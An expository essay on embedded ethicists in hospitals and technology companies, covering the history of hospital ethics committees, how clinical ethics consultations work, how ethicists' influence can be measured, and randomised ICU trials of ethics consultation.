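# What embedded ethicists have changed inside technology companies and hospitals

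## Who are embedded ethicists, and how can their influence be measured?

An embedded ethicist is someone an organisation pays or appoints to raise ethical questions about its decisions and help resolve them. Hospitals have had embedded ethicists for decades, and technology companies began hiring them in the late 2010s. A hospital ethicist may spend an afternoon with a family that cannot agree on whether to take a father off a ventilator, while an ethicist at a technology company may spend it with engineers who want to release a feature in a few days. Despite these differences in daily work, both try to improve decisions from inside the organisation that, in most cases, other people will make.

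### How hospitals came to have them

The hospital role grew out of a shortage of kidney treatment. By 1961 doctors in Seattle could keep people with failed kidneys alive by connecting them to an artificial kidney twice a week. The treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and the first trial had room for ten. Shana Alexander (1962), reporting for *LIFE* magazine, described how the county medical society asked a committee of seven unpaid, anonymous volunteers to choose the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. "We really dumped it on them," one of the doctors said. Physicians first screened out the medically unsuitable and recommended turning away children and anyone over 45. The committee then limited applications to residents of Washington state, because their taxes had paid for the research. To choose among the remaining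 candidates, it weighed their dependants, income, schooling and church work.

Sanford (2009) notes in *What Scribner Wrought* that some writers date the birth of bioethics to this committee and the quarrel over it. The quarrel also helped end the committee's work, because it led Congress in 1972 to extend Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to patients with kidney failure.

A court then gave hospital ethics committees a role in decisions to end life support. Karen Quinlan was in a coma on a respirator, and her father asked for the authority to have it stopped. In its 1976 ruling, *In Re Quinlan*, the New Jersey Supreme Court required the guardian and family to agree to stop, and the attending physicians to conclude that the patient had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state". The physicians then had to consult the hospital's ethics committee. If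 the committee agreed about the prognosis, the doctors could withdraw life support and nobody would face civil or criminal liability. The judges liked spreading responsibility among several people, and they thought that going to court each time would be "impossibly cumbersome".

Later accounts tend to overstate the ruling. The court did not order hospitals in general to set up ethics committees, though *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey paper on clinical ethicists' jobs and pay, credits it with doing so. Heitman (1995) points out in *Institutional Ethics Committees* that the court wrongly believed these committees were already common in hospitals. The question the court gave the committee, whether the patient would wake up, was also more medical than ethical.

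The committees spread anyway. Heitman reports that a presidential commission surveyed 602 hospitals in 1982 and found a committee of this kind in only 3 per cent. In a different survey, the share was 26 per cent in 1983 and 60 per cent in 1985. The surveys covered different hospitals, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the share clearly rose. Maryland made committees compulsory in 1987. Congress considered a national requirement around 1990 but dropped it, partly because nobody knew whether the committees worked.

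The accreditor was less hesitant. From January 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, required each of them to have "a mechanism for the consideration of ethical issues arising in the care of patients", in the wording that the American Medical Association's *Ethics Consultation* (1997) preserves. Accreditation bears on a hospital's Medicare income, so hospitals had a strong reason to comply. By 2021, 97 per cent of the hospitals that answered a national survey by Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, had an ethics programme of some kind. (372 hospitals answered out of 600, and those without a programme presumably had less reason to reply.)

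The Joint Commission's current rule, in *National Performance Goals* (2025), requires only a documented process through which staff, patients and families can address ethical issues. It does not mention an ethicist or a committee. In *The Joint Commission's Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* (2023), Cynthia Barnard, a hospital quality executive, recalls that over thirty years of inspections, most inspectors did not raise ethics and none asked for evidence that the process was effective. The near-universal presence of ethics programmes is therefore very weak evidence of their influence.

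Hospitals run two main kinds of ethics service. In a clinical ethics consultation, a trained person or small team advises on an ethical question about one patient's care. An ethics committee is a standing group that reviews cases or policies, and either advises or decides. The people who do this work are mostly physicians, nurses, social workers and chaplains, with some lawyers, philosophers and theologians. Many do this work on top of another job.

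### What companies hired them to do

No accreditor pushed technology companies in the same direction. Their ethicists arrived at a time of public scandal, such as the revelation in 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. The anthropologist Emanuel Moss and the researcher Jacob Metcalf interviewed the people responsible for ethics, whom they call "ethics owners", at many Silicon Valley companies. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports that some interviewees had titles such as responsible AI lead, ethical AI practice lead and civil liberties lead, and others ran policy, product or legal teams. Some were engineers with an interest in the politics of technology, and others had trained in law, social science or the humanities. Metcalf describes a large part of the job as translating society's demands into something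 a corporation's governance can act on.

The most common ethics unit in technology companies is the responsible-AI team, which works to find and reduce harms from the company's AI products. Some AI companies also have safety teams, which are a separate case because they work on catastrophic risk, with different staff and often different powers. A company may keep its ethics work in one central team or spread it among the product teams, and this choice turned out to matter when several companies broke up their central teams. The reporting line may also matter, because the managers above an ethicist set that person's budget, pay and job security. Hospital ethicists have managers too, but they rarely report up to the executive whose product is under discussion.

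### Advising, setting conditions, refusing

Knowing that an organisation has an ethicist tells an outsider little until they know what happens when the ethicist objects.

Most ethicists can only advise, and a doctor or manager is free to ignore their advice. This is normal in medicine. *The New Organization of Ethics Committees in Italy*, for example, describes the opinions of clinical ethics bodies as generally non-binding. Advice can still strongly influence a decision if the decision-maker trusts the person giving it, or if ignoring it would look bad later.

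Other ethicists can attach conditions when they approve a plan in an ethics review, which is a formal examination of a proposed product, sale or study before it goes ahead. They can require, for example, that the plan's owner drop a feature, test on a particular group first or exclude certain customers. The owner cannot proceed without meeting these conditions.

A few can refuse outright, as the Seattle committee could when it turned down patients who had no other dialysis machine available to them. The authority to approve, refuse or attach conditions is a decision right, while giving advice is not. An AI company can also try to commit to a refusal in advance by writing down a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it says it will add safeguards or stop.

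A body's official label does not determine which of these powers it has. The New Jersey judges quoted the paediatrician Karen Teel, who had described hospital ethics committees as more advisory than enforcing, but they then made legal immunity depend on the committee's agreement. A doctor whose committee disagreed would have had to act without that protection, and probably few would have done so. The committee was nominally a "consultative body" but came close to holding a veto.

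Who starts the process also matters. If an ethicist has to wait for a call, the people most likely to hear an objection can avoid it by not calling. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a survey of staff at one academic hospital, starts from the problem that clinicians may not call even when they face an ethical dilemma. In the 1990s some hospitals let only physicians request a consultation, and Heitman found that most patients and families had never heard of the ethics committee. A mandatory trigger removes the choice by sending certain cases to review without a request. One hospital model brings in the ethicist whenever a patient has spent five days in intensive care.

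### Why influence is hard to see

Claiming that an ethicist changed a decision means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the ethicist, which nobody observes. The Seattle lawyer got this comparison wrong when he told Alexander that the rejected patients "would have died with or without the committee". He was right about the total number of deaths, since ten places save ten people whoever assigns them, but a lottery would have picked a different ten, and some of the patients the committee rejected would have lived.

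Comparing cases that had an ethicist with cases that did not is misleading, because doctors call ethicists to the harder cases. In a hypothetical hospital, patients whose doctors call the ethicist stay twenty days on average, while everyone else stays nine. Doctors there call when a family is in bitter conflict with the staff, and such patients might have stayed twenty-five days without a consultation. In that case, the ethicist would have shortened their stays, even though the raw comparison makes consultation appear to double them.

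Influence is harder to measure in companies because product teams can anticipate the review. A team that expects a refusal may drop its plan before anyone reviews it, which leaves no record of the reviewers' influence. A team may also ask for more than it wants, let the reviewers cut the plan down, and launch what it intended all along, in which case the reviewers would sincerely but wrongly report that they had changed the product.

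Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019), in *Do we understand the intervention*, class ethics support as a "complex intervention", a term from health research for a service with many interacting parts whose active ingredient is hard to identify, unlike a simple intervention such as an insulin injection. They list the outcomes that researchers have used to measure ethics services, including hospital costs, deaths, days on a ventilator, consensus, changes in the treatment plan and whether the family found the ethicist helpful. The most common outcome in trials is length of stay, the number of days a patient spends in hospital or in intensive care. It is easy to count but hard to interpret, because a shorter stay may mean that doctors stopped a futile treatment sooner or that they gave up too soon, so it needs to be read alongside the death rate.

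The record is also lopsided, because successes tend to stay private. The Seattle members would not disclose how many patients they had considered, Maryland's law required committees to keep their records confidential, and Moss and Metcalf found company ethicists trading case studies "semi-secretly" at informal gatherings. An ethicist who has talked a manager out of something has good reason to let the manager take the credit. Failures are more likely to become public, because an employee who has lost an argument, and perhaps a job, has a motive to talk and less to lose. Companies also choose which refusals to announce, and they will naturally prefer the ones that make them look principled.

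The first two tendencies make ethicists look less influential than they are, and the third makes them look more influential. Nobody knows how large any of these effects is, so we can't estimate how often ethicists succeed by counting the known company cases. The cases can show what is possible and under which arrangements.

### A scale for outcomes

Six labels cover what can happen to a decision. The examples are invented.

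| Label | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | The decision-maker took a different course or dropped the plan | Doctors intend to give a dying woman a feeding tube. The ethicist finds a letter in which she refused one, and they leave it out. |
| Narrowed | The plan went ahead with limits | A company sells its shop cameras but, at its reviewers' insistence, removes the feature that guesses customers' ages. |
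| Delayed | The same plan went ahead later | A homework chatbot launches three months late, after extra tests, with nothing altered. |
| Overruled | The ethicist objected and the organisation went ahead | A responsible-AI team advises against software that scores job applicants by voice. A vice-president ships it. |
| Not consulted | Nobody asked, although the question fell within the ethicist's remit | A hospital buys software to allocate beds. Its ethics committee learns of this from a newspaper. |
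| Later reversed | An earlier success came undone | A company stops storing voice recordings on its ethicist's advice. A new chief executive brings them back. |

The comparison is always with what the doctors, the family or the product team had proposed. The same test applies when a committee itself decides, but it can't be used in a case like Seattle's, where the doctors sent five candidates for two places and stated no preference. An ethicist who examines a plan and agrees with it gets no label, even if the conversation helped everyone involved. The scale also doesn't measure whether the ethicist was right, so a consultation that leads doctors to the wrong choice still counts as "changed".

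### How far to trust each kind of evidence

The best evidence comes from randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign patients to an ethics consultation or to ordinary care, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, and the ordinary-care group can be used to estimate what would have happened without the consultation. Several hospitals have run such trials, with mixed results. These trials measure an average effect, so they cannot show whether the ethicist made the difference for a particular patient.

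For single cases, the strongest evidence is a document written at the time, such as meeting minutes, an email or a note in a patient's chart. The writer did not yet know the outcome and had less opportunity to adjust the account to fit it. Such a document can establish that a plan changed after an ethicist objected, but it often leaves open whether someone else, such as a lawyer, also objected before the change.

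The next strongest evidence is an account that both sides confirm. If the ethicist and the manager who wanted the launch both say that the ethicist stopped it, they may both be misremembering, but they are unlikely to have the same motive for saying so. One insider's account is weaker, since people tend to remember their own part in events as larger than it was, but it is often the only source for what was said in a closed meeting.

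Company statements are the weakest evidence of ethicists' influence, because the company picks the case, writes the text and holds the records that could contradict it. A statement against the company's own interest, such as an admission that it overruled its ethicists, is more credible than a claim that it listened to them.

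## What happens when a hospital calls its ethicist?

Most hospital ethics consultations follow the same broad sequence: a request, a chart review, interviews, often a meeting, advice, a note in the patient's record and sometimes a follow-up. The case below is a composite with a fictional patient, and its steps come from published surveys and case reviews.

### One consultation, step by step

A 74-year-old woman has had a severe stroke. On her ninth day in hospital she is unconscious and on a ventilator. Her neurologist wants to give her a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe through which the ventilator could support her for weeks or months. Her daughter refuses. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* (Ilse, Alt-Epping and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 24 such cases at two German university hospitals. Two-thirds of the patients had had a stroke, 22 could not consent to treatment, and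 in 11 cases the patient's representatives had rejected something the doctors proposed.

A nurse who requests an ethics consultation probably doesn't need permission from the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports that every US hospital with an active ethics service lets anyone involved in a case ask for a consultation, and only 2.4 per cent require the attending to agree first. Fifty-five per cent require that someone tell the attending, but only 25 per cent require that someone tell the patient or family, so relatives may first hear of the consultation when the ethicist calls them.

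The ethicist starts by checking the chart for the prognosis and anything the patient said or wrote about her wishes. Her living will covers terminal cancer but not strokes. Patients often have no living will that applies. In the German series, 14 of the 24 patients had no living will, five had one that clearly did not fit their situation, and only three had one that determined the treatment.

The ethicist then interviews the people involved. About nine in ten US ethics services often or always talk one-to-one with staff, and seven in ten do so with the patient or family. 63 per cent regularly visit the patient. In this case, the neurologist admits to being unsure whether the woman will regain speech. The daughter turns out to be afraid that once the ventilator is in, nobody will ever agree to take it out. She doesn't object to the ventilator itself.

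The ethicist may then bring the people involved together. Two-thirds of US services often or always hold a meeting with the clinical staff, and under half hold one that includes the family. In Germany, about five people took part in each discussion, and two members of the ethics committee usually led it. They worked through a template that covers the problem, the medical and social facts, the ethical evaluation and the decision.

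The group agrees that the woman will have a tracheostomy and three weeks of treatment, after which the team will decide again. The team will not restart her heart if it stops. The German consultations often ended in a temporary attempt of this kind. US services recommend a single best course in 46 per cent of cases, describe a range of acceptable ones in 50 per cent, and recommend nothing in the rest. Some services treat advice as optional on principle because they see their job as helping the parties reach their own decision. Schmitz, Groß and Pauli call this a facilitation model in *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (2021).

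The ethicist writes a note. About 81 per cent of US consultations are recorded in the patient's medical record, and 52 per cent are recorded in detail. Three weeks later the ethicist comes back to see what happened. Many services include this step in their procedures, but it is easy to skip. This case counts as "narrowed" on the outcome scale.

### How common this is

The US figures come from two surveys led by the physician Ellen Fox. The first was conducted in 1999 and 2000 and published in 2007. The second repeated 16 questions from the first in 2017 and 2018, and 462 of 599 eligible hospitals took part.

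| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Hospitals whose service handled a case in the past year | 63% | 74% |
| Estimated consultations a year, nationally | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Median consultations a year per service | 3 | 3 |
| Practitioners with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Respondents who thought funding sufficient | 83% | 57% |
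| Services with a formal evaluation process | 28% | 19% |

The national total nearly doubled while the median stayed at three, because almost all of the growth was in hospitals with at least 400 beds. A few services are very busy (one reported 750 cases in a year), but two-thirds handled six or fewer.

About 40 per cent of the people who do this work trained under an experienced colleague, and another 41 per cent taught themselves. The share with graduate training rose from 5 to 8 per cent, but that could be chance. *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for* found that full-time clinical ethicists with a clinical doctorate earn about $188,000 a year on average, but few hospitals employ anyone on those terms. According to the trade report *Data on Ethics Programs Fill Knowledge Gap*, 76 per cent of hospitals fund no staff time specifically for their ethics programme, and the average is 0.3 of a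 full-time post.

Ethics consultation in Germany looks similar, though a little less frequent. Ilse and colleagues put the share of German hospitals with some form of ethics support at half or more. The university hospital in Göttingen, with about 1,500 beds, held 78 case discussions in seven years, or roughly 11 a year, compared with a median of 32 for American hospitals with over 500 beds. In *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care*, a survey of German children's departments, most of the department heads who had an ethics service said they used it about once every four to six months, and 12 of them said they never used it.

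### Does the plan change?

Researchers have mostly asked whether people liked the consultation. In *Clinical ethics consultations*, Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) searched for every study that reported outcomes and found 48. Of these, 31 measured quality, usually meaning satisfaction or perceived usefulness. Nineteen measured something clinical, and only 11 looked at how doctors managed the patient, such as whether the treatment plan or orders changed. The table lists the clearest results, and its first five rows are studies that Bell and colleagues summarise.

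| Setting | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, Texas, 1984–85: 44 consultations | The 24 doctors who had asked for them, with a check of the charts | Plan changed considerably in 18, slightly in 16, not at all in 10 |
| Academic health system, US Midwest: 115 staff | Staff involved in the cases | 32% said the plan changed |
| US university hospital, 1986–87: 51 consultations | The consultants' own records | Consultants advised a do-not-resuscitate order for 13 patients, and doctors wrote 12 |
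| New York teaching hospital, 1990–92: 20 consultations | Researchers, from the charts | Doctors followed the advice in all but one case, sometimes late; that patient died before the consultation was complete |
| German general hospital, 2006–15: 259 consultations | Researchers, from the charts | Staff carried out 90–100% of recommendations, depending on the type of ward |
| Ilse and colleagues, one of the two German hospitals: 10 cases | Researchers, from doctors' closing letters | Staff followed the advice in 9 |

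Doctors nearly always follow the advice, but this doesn't show how often the advice changes their plans. If a service endorses the doctors' plan in eight cases out of ten and opposes it in two, and the doctors ignore it both times, they have followed 80 per cent of its advice without changing any of their plans. The German procedure adds another complication, because the recommendation is usually whatever the people in the room have agreed on. They reached consensus in more than 90 per cent of the 259 consultations, and people tend to carry out a plan they have just agreed to.

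The first two rows are more informative because those studies asked about change directly, but their results differ. In Texas, 77 per cent of plans changed, while 32 per cent of the Midwestern staff reported a change. The questions probably explain some of this gap. The Texan doctors could answer "slightly", and counting only considerable changes lowers their figure to 41 per cent. They had also asked for help themselves, so they were presumably open to persuasion, and one of the researchers chaired the committee they were rating. Still, the medical charts partly supported their answers. In most of the changed plans, the doctors withheld life support they had meant to give, but in seven cases the consultation persuaded them to give life support they had not planned. The evidence for classing these cases as "changed" or "narrowed" is fairly good, because the decision-makers themselves reported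 the changes and the records broadly matched. Two studies about three decades apart are not enough for a national estimate.

Accounts of whether ethics advice was followed also depend on who is asked. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues (2021) asked staff at the University of California's hospitals in San Diego. Among those who had requested a consultation, 93 per cent of the doctors believed that the team had acted on the advice, against 73 per cent of the nurses. The two groups may have had different cases in mind, but a doctor can also sincerely believe that a team accepted the advice while the nurse at the bedside sees the same treatment continue.

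### The calls that come late or never

An ethicist can't affect a decision that the doctors have already made. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* (Mahadevan, Azizi and colleagues, 2024) examined 236 patients at the University of California's hospital in Irvine, where the treating team requests the consult. The median patient had been in the hospital for eight and a half days when the ethicists became involved. The median was seven days for English speakers and twenty for Spanish speakers. Only 30 of the patients spoke Spanish, but the difference is too large to be easily explained by chance, and it remained after adjusting for age. A team that talks to a family through an interpreter may be slower to notice that the family disagrees.

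In the composite case, a call on day twenty would probably have come after the tracheostomy. The daughter would then have been asking doctors to withdraw a treatment rather than not start it, which many people find much harder. It is plausible that late advice has less effect, but the Irvine study did not test this. To avoid late calls, at least one American hospital requires its ethicist to see every patient within 72 hours of going onto a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Bell and colleagues report that doctors there said they would call the ethicist only once a conflict had become intractable if the rule did not exist.

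Many staff never call. In San Diego, at least 85 per cent of each professional group had faced an ethical dilemma, but only 51 per cent of doctors and 35 per cent of nurses had ever requested a consultation. Not knowing about the service was a large part of the reason. A third of the doctors who had never called did not know that it existed, although it is on call at all hours, and 31 per cent of the nurses did not know how to reach it. Another 41 per cent of these doctors had never felt the need for help. They may have been right, but doctors who had overlooked an ethical problem would also have said this.

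Some staff, mostly those lower in the hierarchy, also avoid calling because they fear the senior doctor. Among those who had never called, 11 of 65 nurses said one reason was that the attending would not agree, compared with 2 of 73 doctors. "Ethics is powerless in the face of powerful surgeons," one nurse wrote. Only 5 to 10 per cent of staff replied to this survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the exact shares are unreliable. The difference between the professions is more credible because it fits what others have seen. At the university hospital in Tübingen, all staff, patients and relatives may call the ethics committee, but *The Tübingen Model "Ethics Consultants on the Ward"* reports that the great majority of requests come from doctors and that nurses seem reluctant to ask.

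How often senior doctors block requests for an ethics consultation is unknown. Formal vetoes have almost disappeared in the US, where 9 per cent of services required the attending physician's permission in 2000 and 2.4 per cent do today. But a doctor can also veto a request informally with a remark in the corridor, and if a nurse then drops the request, there is no record of it. The evidence consists of comments and anecdotes. All of these blocked requests would be labelled "not consulted" on the outcome scale, and researchers are less able to count that outcome than any other.

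As for families, no good figures show how many want a consultation and are afraid to ask for one.

Many small hospitals hold few ethics consultations or none. Half of all US general hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Fox and colleagues found that only 55 per cent of these had handled a consultation in the past year. Small hospitals that had a service averaged 1.7 cases, compared with 74.5 at hospitals with 500 beds or more. Small hospitals have fewer patients and presumably fewer agonising cases, but consultations per bed also rise steeply with size. In *Determinants of Consultation Volume*, Fox and Duke (2021) attribute this mainly to ethics staffing and only indirectly to size. *Making More Protected Time for Clinical Ethics Work* (2023) reports a similar link across 104 children's hospitals, where those with more paid ethics hours also had more consultations. The causation could run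 either way, because a hospital with many requests has a reason to hire ethics staff. A team that sees one case a year gets very little practice, and its colleagues have few reminders that it exists. Even so, most respondents at small hospitals considered their funding sufficient.

### Can a consultation succeed without changing anything?

Many ethicists would say that counting changed plans is the wrong way to judge a consultation. A third of the German neurology cases began with uncertainty and no open conflict, and a doctor who doesn't know what to do may have no plan to change. Other doctors have the right plan and need to know that it is defensible. In the Midwestern survey, where only 32 per cent reported a new plan, more than 80 per cent said the consultation had validated the team's approach, and more than 70 per cent said it had helped resolve a problem in the patient's care. People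 also want different things from the service. *Nurses and Physicians Find Ethics Consults Helpful but for Different Reasons* (2022), which surveyed 842 employees at a children's hospital, found that nurses mainly valued help with communication, while physicians were more likely to value a recommendation.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to detect. An ethics service that approved everything would also validate the team's approach, and some San Diego nurses thought theirs did: "Ethics just rubberstamps for the doctors." One way to tell the difference is to check whether the ethicists ever advise against the team's plan. In Texas they clearly did, in both directions.

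Families should also notice if a consultation brings clarity and calm, but they are less enthusiastic than the staff. In the New York study, 96 per cent of physicians and 95 per cent of nurses thought the consultation had been of at least some help, compared with 65 per cent of patients and relatives. Only 17 patients and relatives answered, so the gap is uncertain. Most hospitals cannot check it against their own experience. Only a minority have a formal evaluation process, and just 7.6 per cent of those mentioned surveying participants.

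## Do ethics consultations change outcomes in controlled trials?

Ethics consultations may shorten the time that dying patients spend in intensive care, but the evidence is weak, and nobody has shown that they change how many patients die. Four randomised trials, three in the United States and one in Taiwan, have compared consultation with usual care in a total of just over a thousand intensive care patients. Reviewers for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, screened about 9,000 records for *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (2019) and found no other controlled study that qualified.

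### Two trials that started from a conflict

Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician at the University of California, San Diego, led the first two trials. The earlier one, from 2000, took place at a single California hospital. Nurses identified patients whose care involved a conflict of values, and the researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to be offered an ethics consultation and 35 to receive usual care. In each group, 21 patients died. Among the patients who died, those in the ethics group had spent an average of nine fewer days in intensive care than those in the usual-care group, and 3.7 days on a ventilator compared with 11.4. These reductions are large, but they are based on only 42 patients, and the margin of error for the nine-day difference runs from one day to seventeen.

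The 2003 trial repeated the experiment in seven hospitals with 551 patients, whose average age was 67. The conflicts were over questions such as whether to continue aggressive treatment or switch to comfort care, and the consultation began within 24 hours of a nurse's request. Among patients who died, those who had a consultation averaged 6.4 days in intensive care, compared with 7.9 for those who did not, and 6.5 days on a ventilator, compared with 8.2, according to Nanavaty in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. Bell and colleagues note that most of the time saved came from patients who would otherwise have stayed ten days or more. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004), a summary of the trial, reports that outcomes for survivors did not change.

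Even these modest reductions are less certain than they look. Schneiderman's team reported that the shorter stay in intensive care was unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.03). But when the Cochrane reviewers recalculated the margin of error from the published averages, it ranged from 3.4 days fewer to half a day more, which includes no difference. The two results probably conflict because a few patients stay for many weeks, and statistical tests vary in how much weight they give those patients.

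### An ethicist for everyone after five days

Ethics consultation might help more if the ethicist arrives before a conflict starts rather than after. Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, tested this idea at California Pacific Medical Center, a large community hospital in San Francisco. Between 2007 and 2010 they enrolled 384 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days, and randomly assigned 174 of them to a bioethicist, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. The ethicist met the patient and family, asked what the patient would want and looked for disagreements that might be developing. Schildmann and colleagues describe how the ethicist then tried to prevent these, for example by passing on information or raising the subject of resuscitation. If that was not enough, a formal ethics consultation followed.

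The ethicist's involvement made no measurable difference. Among patients who died, both groups had spent 11 days in intensive care, and those assigned to the ethicist had spent slightly longer on a ventilator (14.6 days against 13.7). The negative result did not come from a sceptic, since Schneiderman was one of the researchers.

One explanation is that many of these patients had no conflict for an ethicist to resolve. Schneiderman's earlier trials enrolled only patients over whom a conflict had arisen or was about to. Butler, who ran a 2025 trial of support for patients' families, similarly told the medical journalist Kusterbeck that ethicists cannot see every critically ill patient, so hospitals should screen for early signs of conflict. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has compared the two ways of choosing patients within one trial. The San Francisco trial and the 2003 trial also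 both enrolled fewer patients than their sample-size calculations required. The San Francisco trial could therefore have missed a small benefit, and the simplest explanation for the disagreement may be that one or both results are partly luck.

### The trial in Taiwan

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, ran the smallest trial and reported the largest effects. When a doctor or nurse in one of three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital asked for an ethics consultation, the researchers randomly assigned the patient to receive one (33 patients) or to usual care (29). Attending physicians could override the assignment, so two patients in the ethics group never had a consultation and four in the usual-care group had one. The researchers rightly analysed all patients in the groups they were first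 assigned to, which would tend to understate any real effect.

The ethics group spent a median of 25 days in hospital and the usual-care group 70, but most of that 45-day gap probably has nothing to do with ethics. After the conflict arose, the medians were 7 and 21 days, a gap of 14. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but it suggests that about 30 of the 45 days accumulated before the conflict, and so before patients were assigned to a group. The usual-care patients had apparently already been in hospital much longer. Chen and colleagues checked that the groups were similar in age, sex and other illnesses, but did not compare how long patients had already been in hospital. Patients who have already spent seven weeks there may also be harder to discharge, so even the 14-day gap is doubtful. The gap in intensive care, 17 days against 30, does seem to have arisen after the conflict.

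The researchers also report that 85 per cent of the ethics group reached a consensus about the goal of care, against 24 per cent of the usual-care group. But usual care required the family and the staff to agree on a goal, while a consultation only required someone to follow one of the acceptable options the ethicist had suggested. If an ethicist listed three options and one was what the doctors were already doing, the case could count as a consensus even if the family never agreed. The researchers also asked only the staff whether there was a consensus.

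The four trials compare as follows, with the ethics group first in each pair.

| Trial | Patients | Who could have an ethicist | Died in hospital | Days in intensive care | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | 70 | Patients with a conflict that nurses had spotted | 60% v 60% | 9 fewer (patients who died) | No comparable figure |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 551 | The same | 63% v 58% | 6.4 v 7.9 (patients who died) | 8.7 v 11.6 (patients who died) |
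| Andereck and colleagues | 384 | Anyone in intensive care for five days | 32% v 25% | 11 v 11 (patients who died) | 23 v 21 (patients who died) |
| Chen and colleagues | 62 | Patients for whom staff requested a consultation | 79% v 72% | 17 v 30 (all patients) | 25 v 70 (all patients) |

### Combining the results

The Cochrane review pooled deaths from all four trials and found that patients in the ethics groups were about 10 per cent more likely to die in hospital (relative risk 1.10, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.23). The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to an increase of nearly a quarter. About 46 per cent of the usual-care patients died, so the central estimate would mean four or five extra deaths per hundred patients. The 2003 trial carries about two-thirds of the weight, but the death rate was also higher with an ethicist in two of the other trials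 and equal in the third.

This result could easily be chance, but the trials are too small to support the claim, often made by commentators, that consultation does not affect mortality. The Cochrane reviewers point out that a rise in mortality would not be very surprising, because staff often call an ethicist to discuss limiting treatment, and some patients would rather die than continue it.

In a 2018 trial of a family-support programme that did not involve ethicists, patients in the programme also died in hospital more often and had shorter stays in intensive care, but by six months the difference in deaths had disappeared. Lamas, a commentator cited by the medical news site MDedge, thought this suggested that the programme had shortened the process of dying for people with a dismal prognosis and had not killed people who would otherwise have done well. The same may be true of ethics consultation,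 but the ethics trials counted deaths only up to discharge. Following patients for longer would help show whether it is.

Several research teams have also pooled lengths of stay, usually by combining ethics consultation with other ways of helping families to decide.

| Pooled analysis | What it covers | Stay in intensive care | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au, Couillard and colleagues (2018), in *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* | Ethics consultation only | 4.65 days shorter (interval 0.44 to 8.86) | No figure in the summary |
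| Bibas, Peretz-Larochelle and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* | 13 trials, three of them on ethics consultation | 2.11 days shorter among patients who died; no clear difference among all patients | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.08) |
| Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* | 15 trials, two of them on ethics consultation | Slightly shorter among patients who died; no difference among all patients | 1.05 (0.97 to 1.15) |

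Au and colleagues' estimate, an average reduction of 4.65 days in intensive care, is the most impressive but the least trustworthy. Neither of the two largest trials found a reduction of even two days, so the average must depend heavily on smaller studies with much bigger effects. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2022) cites another pooled estimate, a reduction of 1.21 days, which is closer to what the large trials found.

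The figures for all patients provide almost no evidence about ethicists. Bibas and colleagues based their all-patient estimate on six trials and included none of the American ethics trials. Wang and colleagues used the 2003 trial for length of stay among patients who died, but they used only the data on deaths from the San Francisco trial, so its negative result on length of stay is not in their average. Even so, they considered the remaining effect too small to matter much in practice.

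These analyses also leave open whether any benefit requires an ethicist. Bibas and colleagues include a trial in which a specially trained nurse or social worker helped families and staff talk to each other. Where doctors withdrew life support, they did so after 7.2 days with the facilitator and 16.5 days without, a bigger difference than in either of the large ethics trials. *Ethics consults the talking cure*, a 1998 commentary on an earlier study, observed that the ethicists in that study worked mainly as mediators rather than telling everyone what was right. All four ethics trials compared the ethicist with usual care, and none with someone else who had the time to sit down with the family, so they cannot show whether any benefit came from the ethicist's expertise or from the conversation.

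### How counting only the dead can mislead

The most serious weakness of the American trials is that the gains appear only among patients who died. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but the consultation may itself have affected who died, so the patients who died in one group may not be comparable with those who died in the other.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. A trial has two groups of 100 patients. In each, 40 will die after 12 days whatever anyone does, and 50 will recover and leave intensive care after 10 days. The other ten improve and leave on day 4 if they receive usual care, but if there is a consultation, their families agree to stop life support and they die on day 4.

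| | Usual care | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Died after 12 days | 40 | 40 |
| Died after 4 days | 0 | 10 |
| Left alive after 4 days | 10 | 0 |
| Left alive after 10 days | 50 | 50 |
| Average stay, all patients | 10.2 days | 10.2 days |
| Average stay, patients who died | 12.0 days | 10.4 days |

Consultation did not shorten anyone's stay, and ten people died who would otherwise have lived, but the researchers would report that it shortened the stay of dying patients by 1.6 days. If the extra deaths came late, they would instead lengthen the average stay and hide a real benefit.

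The registry entry for the San Francisco trial, Veeva's *Proactive ethics intervention to improve intensive care unit ICU care*, lists a shorter stay among non-survivors as one of the trial's aims. Planning the comparison in advance guards against picking a flattering group after seeing the data, but it does not solve the problem that the group forms after randomisation.

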